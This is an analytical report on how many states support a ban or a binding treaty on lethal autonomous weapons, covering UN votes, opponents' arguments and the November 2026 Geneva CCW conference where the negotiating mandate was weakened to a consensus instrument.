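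Some of the missing votes are not evidence of a state's views. Palestine and Venezuela both co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. Counting them, 25 states on the list supported it by voting for it or co-sponsoring it. Venezuela is also missing from the committee's roll call on a nuclear disarmament resolution it had co-sponsored that autumn, so its absence was not specific to autonomous weapons. Bolivia voted yes in 2024, and its missing vote in 2025 does not indicate opposition.

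The three abstentions are more informative. An abstention does not withdraw an earlier call for a ban, and a government could abstain because it found a resolution too weak. But that is unlikely to explain Argentina's change, because it had supported the 2024 text, which was no stronger on a ban. Argentina is on the list because of what it wanted in 2016, so the vote is better evidence of its attitude in 2025.

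Of the 164 states that voted yes in 2025, 141 had never been on the ban list. Stop Killer Robots names 31 sponsors, and 21 of them were not on the list, including Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland.

Five of the eight states that the Campaign listed in March 2020 as declared opponents of a treaty also voted for the 2024 resolution: Australia, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Israel and Türkiye abstained, and Russia voted no.

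## How many states want a binding treaty

By April 2025, 129 states had supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, more than four times the number that had called for a ban by 2020. The numbers differ partly because campaigners began after 2020 to count support for a "legally binding instrument", which a government can want without wanting a complete ban.

### From a ban to a binding instrument

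Sri Lanka and Algeria argued at the 2020 Geneva talks that the eleven guiding principles of 2019 were not enough, and Algeria wanted a legal foundation for them, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). In 2021 the ICRC recommended a two-tier design for such a law, and Caribbean governments proposed nearly the same design in a September 2023 declaration of CARICOM, their regional community. The declaration called for a prohibition on "unpredictable or uncontrollable" weapons and those used against people, "while implementing regulations" for the rest, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide on a website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty.

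States on the ban list adopted similar language. Pakistan, the first to call for a ban, argued in March 2023 for an instrument with "prohibitions and regulations". In 2024 Cuba still asked for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, together with rules for semi-autonomous ones, including drones. Combining prohibitions with regulations also suited governments that had stayed off the ban list. Bulgaria, which did not support a ban treaty in 2020, asked in 2024 for a two-tier protocol to the CCW.

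Support for a treaty shrinks as its proposed content becomes more specific. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) summarises 58 submissions from states and groups of states. Of these, 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation and 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument, but only 12 mentioned a need to prohibit weapons that target people. China proposed sorting the weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and banning only the latter, and it warned that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence. Austria wanted to prohibit any weapon whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. A treaty that satisfied China might still allow many of the weapons Austria wanted to prohibit.

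### How the treaty count works

Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team that Stop Killer Robots created in 2021 and launched in 2022, sorts countries into supporters, opponents and those that have not declared a position. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes supporters as states that "have expressed general support" for a binding instrument "since our monitoring began". The total is therefore cumulative, like the ban list, and a government can be counted without endorsing a particular text, date or forum.

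To count as support for a treaty, a state's statement has to ask for binding law. Bosnia and Herzegovina called for clear international "standards and regulations" in 2024, and Canada acknowledged that a binding instrument was one option, but the researchers recorded both states as undeclared.

It is less certain whether a joint statement is enough. India, Belarus and North Korea belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has called for a binding instrument since 2018, yet all three are listed as opponents. A group's appeal evidently does not outweigh a member's own statements. The team has not explained how it classifies members that make no statement of their own, and this could affect dozens of small states that rarely speak on the subject individually.

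| Date | Support | Oppose | Undecided | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 129 | 12 | 54 | *The Political Landscape* |
| January 2026 | 127 | 12 | 53 | Fleck |
| August 2026 | 130 | not given | not given | Stop Killer Robots |

The middle row comes from Fleck's *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which describes the 127 as supporters of a ban, although the underlying data concern a binding instrument. The apparent loss of two supporters is probably due to the omission of the UN's two observers, the Holy See and Palestine, rather than to two governments changing their minds. Both observers had called for a ban. The April 2025 figures add up to 195, which is the UN's 193 members plus the observers, while Fleck's add up to 192. Omitting the observers would still leave one undecided country unaccounted for.

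Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) gave a total of 130 states in favour of a binding treaty, one more than sixteen months earlier. Nearly all of the growth came before those sixteen months. In 2020, only around 40 countries in the Human Rights Watch survey had individually called for new international rules.

### Regional declarations, a joint appeal and two wars

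More than 30 countries called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument at a regional meeting in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023. CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, made a similar call in September. In April 2024, members of ECOWAS, the West African economic community, met in Sierra Leone and adopted the Freetown Communiqué, which also called for a binding instrument. Austria held a conference in Vienna later that month, and 32 states had endorsed its chair's summary by August. The summary affirmed a commitment to work for "an international legal instrument".

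These meetings added fewer new supporters than their attendance figures suggest, because many participants already supported a treaty. Of the 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean, 15 were on the ban list by 2018, so Belén and the CARICOM declaration together can have added at most 18. Fourteen of those 18 are CARICOM members that could be credited to either event. ECOWAS had 15 members in April 2024, but Ghana had called for a ban in 2015 and Sierra Leone had asked for a binding instrument in 2021 on behalf of eleven states, which leaves at most 13 new supporters. The Philippines hosted 26 Indo-Pacific states and six observers in Manila in 2023, but *The Political Landscape* mentions no joint call for a treaty from that meeting.

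Even on these generous assumptions, the Latin American, Caribbean and West African declarations account for only about a third of the rise from around 40 to 129. Some of the remainder may reflect a difference in method, because the lower figure excludes joint statements and the higher one may not. Many of the other additional states are probably from the rest of Africa, as most African states now support a treaty.

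In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC issued a joint appeal that gave treaty supporters a deadline. They asked for "specific prohibitions and restrictions" and did not seek a blanket ban, either then or when they renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). No public tally links particular states to either appeal.

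The wars in Ukraine and Gaza changed the arguments about a treaty more visibly than the number of states supporting one. Mexico had once called its proposal preventive, but at the Geneva conference in November 2026 Brazil's delegate told the others that "we are late". Stop Killer Robots cites autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine and harm to civilians linked to Israel's use of military AI in Gaza. The Gaza example supports this treaty less well, because a system that helps people find targets is different from one that attacks without further approval. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) also draws this distinction. The UN and the ICRC had still not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons when they renewed their appeal. War may also have made some governments warier of giving up a weapon. Estonia and Poland, which both border Russia, oppose a treaty,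 although Estonia was already sceptical in 2020.

### Twelve opponents and their case

The twelve states listed as opponents are Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Political Landscape* and Fleck both drew on Automated Decision Research and give the same names nine months apart. Automated Decision Research's own reporting is consistent with this list. It found eight opponents among the countries that spoke most often at the expert group's March 2026 session, and the frequent speakers it named include eight of the twelve.

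Six of the twelve (Australia, Estonia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, so a vote for it is not evidence that a government wants a treaty.

The list of twelve also leaves out some reluctant governments. France and Türkiye are not on it, though both were among the eight declared opponents in 2020. France said in 2023 that it was ready to negotiate measures without deciding what form they would take. Yet in November 2026 France, Türkiye, Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea resisted a binding law and favoured a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

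Opponents mainly argue that existing law is sufficient. Australia added in 2024 that states should first agree on how international humanitarian law (IHL) applies, and that there is "no express IHL requirement" for human control. Brazil, in its submission, found "an implicit requirement" for meaningful human control in the same body of law. Their disagreement weakens the claim that the present rules are clear enough. Austria argued that IHL covers only part of the problem, because police and others are likely to use such weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law matters more.

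India calls a treaty "premature" and fears that it would widen the technology gap between states. Canada, which has not taken a side, said it was unclear which gaps in the law a new instrument would fill. Supporters can answer Canada with the Geneva draft, which by 2026 contained specific rules on targets, duration and area. India's concern is harder to answer, because a treaty that restricted newcomers while advanced militaries stayed out would leave the newcomers worse off.

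The United States made the fullest case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes. It argued that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack them, and that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. The first claim is plausible for a missile that steers more accurately towards a target a person has chosen, but that doesn't show that a weapon which chooses the target itself is safer. Human Rights Watch warns that such weapons could misidentify people and leave nobody accountable. A two-tier treaty would ban only some types of autonomous weapon, so the case for it doesn't depend on all of them being inherently indiscriminate.

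The American paper also argued that states can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that ratify it and states that do not. Every treaty creates this division, including the CCW's existing protocols. The argument about speed is weaker because the United States proposed five more years of expert work to produce the non-binding text.

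### States ready to negotiate

On 5 September 2025, Brazil delivered a statement for 42 countries, including the Nordic states, saying they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" on the basis of the expert group's draft. Joining the statement required more than general support for a treaty, because governments had to commit themselves to a text and a next step.

| Date | States ready | What raised the total |
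|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Brazil's joint statement |
| End of 2025 | 46 | Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria |
| March 2026 | 72 | 26 more states, in national and group statements |
| September 2026 | 76 | Four new signatories to an updated joint statement |

The total rose by 34 in a year, but Brazil's joint statement gained only five signatories, from 42 to 47. The largest increase came in March 2026, when the African members of the CCW made a group statement that Automated Decision Research counted. Some of the 76 states may therefore have been less active supporters than those that signed with Brazil.

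The test is looser in another respect, because the states said they were ready to negotiate "an instrument" without saying that it must be binding. Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a legal instrument, so the 76 are not simply the most committed of the 130.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the November 2026 conference, again counted support for legally binding rules. The figure of 98 does not show a rise from 76, because supporting a binding instrument is a different commitment from accepting the expert group's text as a basis for talks. It is lower than 130 partly because the count of 130 includes states outside the CCW and statements from earlier years. At the end of the conference, Reuters put support for binding rules at around 100 countries.

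### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW parties met from 16 November to decide what would follow the expert group, whose mandate was ending. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the issue, proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end, in his draft mandate of 23 October, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The main alternative was the American plan for five years of work on a non-binding text.

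Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold reported from Geneva that a clear majority of states still backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen supported the one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. They also disagreed about whether an agreement would create new rules or chiefly "clarify" and "codify" old ones.

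The treaty's supporters then made concessions through Friday night. The proposed protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and later one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no mention of whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft contained neither phrase, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

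Løvold, who writes for a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, held Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Diplomats quoted in the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. Both accounts can be right, because the United States had opposed a binding treaty from the start and the final objections reportedly came from Russia. The head of the Russian delegation was said to lack instructions to accept any negotiations.

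The result leaves a treaty possible. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). That is close to a two-tier design. But any party can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding, and the states that removed "negotiate" have given no sign that they would accept a protocol in 2028.

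Some of the treaty's supporters could not take part in the negotiations because they had not joined the CCW. On the last day, delegates from Egypt, which had called for a ban in 2014, shouted at the chair over this exclusion.

### Ways around a veto

Article 8 of the CCW allows negotiations to start without consensus. One or more states send a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 of the 128 parties, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the convention.

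Of the 76 states ready to negotiate, 70 are CCW parties, enough for a majority if they all backed the proposal. But they declared their readiness in general terms, and the 47 behind Brazil's statement said they were working towards "a consensus outcome". If six of the 70 did not back the proposal, it would need new supporters to reach a majority. A majority might also be able to open the conference but not adopt a protocol there, because Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus.

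A treaty made outside the CCW would avoid that difficulty. FES, a German political foundation, had already predicted that the parties would never agree a negotiating mandate in Geneva, and Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about new law would have to pursue it elsewhere. Costa Rica had asked in 2024 for a mandate under the UN that would be open to all. But 27 of that year's 58 submissions called the CCW the preferable or an appropriate forum, including those from Argentina, Bulgaria and Chile, which all wanted a binding instrument. China also insisted on consensus. Supporters of moving the talks would have to persuade such governments to follow them, or accept a treaty with fewer members than the 130 states counted as wanting one.

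Two target dates for a treaty have now passed. The Campaign had hoped for one by the end of 2019, but in November 2018 Russia blocked the start of negotiations and cut the time allotted to the following year's talks, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Guterres and the ICRC's president had wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of that year. Negotiations have not begun, and the new mandate runs until 2028.
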